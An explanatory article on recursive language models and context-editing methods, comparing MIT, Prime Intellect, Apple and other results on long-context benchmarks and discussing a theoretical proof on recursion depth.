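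Counting is less sensitive to errors, since one wrong label changes the total by only one. But the errors don't fully cancel out. In the example of the complaint letters, suppose that 2,140 of the 10,000 letters are about late delivery and that the sub-calls mislabel 2% of each kind. They miss 43 late-delivery letters and wrongly count 157 others, because there are more of the others to mislabel. The total comes to about 2,254, or 5% too high. With ten times as many letters, it would still be about 5% too high.

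Cost and delay also limit how much a model can read, and deeper recursion can make both less predictable. On OOLONG, going from depth 1 to depth 2 improved GPT-5's accuracy by half a point but raised its average cost from $0.43 to $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25 at depth 2. The average fell to $0.51 at depth 3, so a few unusually expensive runs probably account for most of the increase at depth 2.

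### Prime Intellect's prediction and tests

Prime Intellect titled its post of 1 January *Recursive Language Models: the paradigm of 2026*. The prediction was more about training than about MIT's software. The company expected the next major breakthrough to come from models that learn to manage their own context through reinforcement learning, which would let agents work on tasks lasting weeks or months. It had not yet trained a model this way, so it ran its tests with existing models.

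Its version differs from MIT's in several ways. The user's prompt goes straight into the root model's window, and only additional data stays outside. Sub-calls can run in parallel, and only they can use tools such as web search. The root model has to write its answer into a variable, which it can revise until it marks the answer as ready.

Prime Intellect ran GPT-5-mini 50 times on each of four kinds of task:

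| Task | RLM compared with the plain model |
|---|---|
| OOLONG, using transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games | Better |
| Copying a short text exactly | Better |
| Web research | Worse, unless the instructions suggested a strategy |
| Mathematics with Python | Worse |

The RLM took considerably longer on all four. The mathematics result counts most against the method, because both versions had Python and the RLM could have worked exactly as the plain model did. Prime Intellect suspects that GPT-5-mini was too used to a standard Python tool and expects training to close the gap. Advice on how to use sub-calls made the mathematics score worse.

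The company also broke down the OOLONG results by type of data, which shows more clearly what sets the limit. On lists where each entry already had a label, the RLM counted the labels with ordinary code, made no sub-calls, and got perfect scores at every length. On the transcripts, where a model has to understand what it reads, the RLM was far ahead of the plain model at about 1.5 million characters, or 300,000 to 400,000 tokens, but both failed beyond that. The open model GLM 4.6 also dropped to zero on the transcripts, at about 1.75 million characters.

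On lists without labels, the kind MIT used, the RLM did worse than plain GPT-5-mini. MIT had found an improvement on these lists with the larger GPT-5 as the root model, so the strength of the root model may explain the difference.

Advice on strategy could also lower a model's score. GLM 4.6 nearly doubled its score on web research when it ran as an RLM. When it was also given the strategy that had helped GPT-5-mini, its score fell to just over half the plain model's, apparently because it stopped making sub-calls when told to make many.

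The company later acted on its prediction: the coding agent that Karten and colleagues built around the RLM is a Prime Intellect product.

### Attempts to repeat the MIT results

The most useful replication comes from Apple. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, ran the same two models on three of MIT's tests, with the same numbers of questions. They ran the RLM with and without sub-calls:

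| Test | Model | RLM, MIT | RLM, Apple | No sub-calls, MIT | No sub-calls, Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 65.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 88.0 | 89.7 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 56.0 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 53.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | 44.7 | 37.1 | 46.0 | 36.3 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 48.0 | 45.7 | 43.5 | 39.1 |

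The scores for the full RLM replicated fairly well, differing by less than eight points at most, but the effect of sub-calls did not replicate. In four of the six rows, one team found that sub-calls helped and the other found that they hurt. OOLONG was the only benchmark where both teams found that they helped, and GPT-5's gain there shrank from 20 points to 2.5.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion isn't the main reason RLMs work. That seems right for finding things in a long text, and MIT's own results support this. The conclusion is less well supported for texts where every line matters, because these comparisons don't include the OOLONG-Pairs benchmark, on which MIT found a 14-point gain from sub-calls.

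They also report that an RLM with sub-calls usually does worse than the plain model on texts that fit in the context window. But MIT reported that the RLM overtakes plain GPT-5 at 16,384 tokens, far below the size of the window. Some of the Apple results don't fit the rule either. On OOLONG, whose 131,000 tokens fit in GPT-5's window, the RLM scored 53.0 against 44.0 for GPT-5 alone.

Their own proposal, SRLM, runs the task eight times and picks one attempt. It first keeps the attempts that gave the most common answer, then favors those in which the model was more confident and wrote less. Taken literally, the second step can't change the answer, because all the remaining attempts agree, so much of the gain may come from simple voting. GPT-5's score on OOLONG rose from 53.0 to 65.5, and to 60.7 even without sub-calls. If eight attempts do so much better than one, the answer from a single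 RLM run depends a good deal on luck. Eight attempts presumably also use about eight times as many tokens, even if they run side by side and take no longer.

Wang's reproduction, which tested deeper recursion, is smaller and harder to interpret. It used 20 questions per test and ran each set-up once:

| Set-up | S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | OOLONG, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
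| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

The finding that depth 1 improves accuracy on complex tasks depends entirely on DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1. But according to an appendix, DeepSeek without the RLM had found the answers and scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of the required short answers. So the RLM may have improved the formatting more than the reasoning. Kimi K2, which didn't have this formatting problem, lost more than 26 points.

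The small sample also makes the results less certain. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek went from no failures to three at depth 1 and six at depth 2. If depth made no difference, a question that failed under only one set-up would be equally likely to fail under either. Three such failures would then all fall on the same side one time in four, and six would do so about one time in 32. The evidence against depth 2 is therefore stronger than the evidence against depth 1. All the OOLONG inputs had at most 65,536 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about very long texts.

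In one S-NIAH question, the text contained an invented "magic number" for the model to find. At depth 2, DeepSeek instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training. In another case, Kimi K2 returned a line of code that would have printed the answer, rather than the answer itself. Every Kimi K2 run as an RLM failed at first because MIT's software couldn't process the way the model marked its reasoning, and Wang had to add a fix.

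The method made the models much slower. At depth 1, DeepSeek took 89.3 seconds to answer an S-NIAH question that it could answer without it in 3.6 seconds, and Kimi K2's average time reached 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Slower runs didn't always use more tokens. DeepSeek used fewer on S-NIAH at depth 2 than at depth 1, which Wang attributes partly to runs that crashed early.

### What the ICML proof covers

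*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proves that recursion can greatly reduce how much a model has to keep in its context window. However, the proof is about long reasoning, not reading long texts.

Their idealized model is the one that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* also uses, in which a call hands a smaller problem to a fresh workspace and gets back only the answer. Let *S* be the largest number of tokens that any one call can hold. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

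| Levels of calls | What the system can solve |
|---|---|
| No sub-calls | Every problem that takes up to *S* steps, and none that needs much more than *S*² |
| Any fixed number | Every problem that a computer with memory of size *S* can solve |
| No limit | Every problem that takes up to about 2^*S* steps |

Unlimited depth helps so much because each call has to hold only the problem and the number of the step it is working out. That number takes only 20 binary digits in a computation of a million steps, and 30 in one of a billion. If a call needs the result of an earlier step, it makes another call to get it. This saves space, but the calls may have to nest almost as deep as the number of steps. Unless the system stores earlier answers, it may also work out the same step many times.

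Yang and colleagues compare their work directly with MIT's, but only in theory. They group RLMs with other shallow methods and write that methods with a fixed depth are no more powerful than summarization, the basis of compaction. If this applied fully to RLMs, it would undercut one of MIT's main arguments.

The method probably doesn't remove the limit, because the upper bound for a fixed depth counts everything a call stores, including its workspace. An RLM's REPL can hold millions of tokens outside the model's window, so the relevant limit would be the computer's memory. The theorem also covers only what a model could solve if it never made a mistake. In practice, a summary can leave out an essential detail, and the theorem doesn't measure how often that happens.

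The proof also assumes that *S* is at least as large as the input, so the whole problem already fits in the window. Yang and colleagues write that when the task is to find a phrase in a long text, recursion helps only once the relevant part is in the window, or if the model has some other way to fetch it. An RLM can fetch it by running code on the stored prompt.

The Stanford seminar slides give a range of *S* to *S*² steps for depth 1. In the formal definitions used for the proof, depth 1 means no sub-calls. If the slides count depth the same way, the limit applies to a plain model and not to MIT's standard RLM.

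The experiments tested a small model trained to reason recursively, but didn't include an RLM. The small model solved 98% of easy logic puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Guessing would get 50%, and the much larger Qwen3-235B, without such training, got 51.4% on the hard puzzles. On a small version of the board game Go, the recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in its context at once, while a model that wrote out all its reasoning needed up to 16,356.

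### Models that edit their own context

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context Language Models* that an RLM keeps the prompt outside its window but can't remove anything from its own history. That history grows because whatever the root model's code prints stays in it. They built Context Language Models (CLMs), which can edit everything in their window.

The harness copies the model's context into a file, and the model can change that file with ordinary commands. On the next turn, it reads the edited version. If *c* is the context and *t* the turn, an ordinary model only adds to what is there:

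*c*(*t* + 1) = *c*(*t*) + new text

A CLM can replace the context with anything it derives from the old one:

*c*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*c*(*t*))

In one run, a CLM managing several subagents kept a scoreboard of their progress in its context. It edited the scoreboard 163 times and never needed more than about 8,000 tokens.

Shao and colleagues tested their method, the CLM, against RLMs. On BrowseComp-Plus, with the model Qwen3.6-27B and a limit of 32,000 tokens, the CLM scored highest at 59.4%. Compaction in the style of OpenAI's Codex came second at about 53%, ahead of the RLM. MIT had found that the RLM beat compaction on the same test, but MIT gave the RLM 1,000 documents as a stored prompt. Here, each method had to fetch documents with a search tool, so the RLM's prompt contained only a short question and the RLM had little to gain from storing it.

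The researchers' other test, ContextBench, has a similar bias. It checks whether a model can keep certain lines, update a Sudoku board or recall stored values while new messages keep arriving. No existing method, including the RLM, did this perfectly. But every message goes directly into the model's window, and the rules forbid a harness from moving it out first, as an RLM does with a prompt.

The two approaches could work together, as Shao and colleagues say. An RLM can keep a huge text outside the context window until the model needs part of it, and a CLM can delete that part after use. A CLM alone doesn't remove the limit on how much the model can read, because text has to enter the window before the model can edit it.

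Editing a context takes extra computation. Model providers reuse their earlier work on the unchanged beginning of a context, but they must process everything after a change again. In an example with 20,000 tokens of context and a 500-token reply, a turn with an edit in the middle takes about four times as much computation as one that only adds text, and a turn with an edit at the start takes 7.7 times as much. CLMs still used less computation overall on BrowseComp-Plus because their contexts stayed shorter. Editing also creates a security risk, because a malicious instruction that a model copies into its own context can keep affecting its work on later turns.

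Weaker models also have to learn when to edit. In a training experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-9B initially scored 28.8% on BrowseComp-Plus as a CLM and 34.7% with compaction. Reinforcement learning raised the CLM score to 42.5% and the compaction score to 42.1%, and the CLM then used about 40% less computation. Prime Intellect had predicted something close to this in January, though the title of its article named a different method.

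NVIDIA found similar differences between models in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a November 2026 report on models that decide when and what to compact. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT 6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21% to 56%. Other models compacted much more or much less often, and changing the prompt changed when they started.
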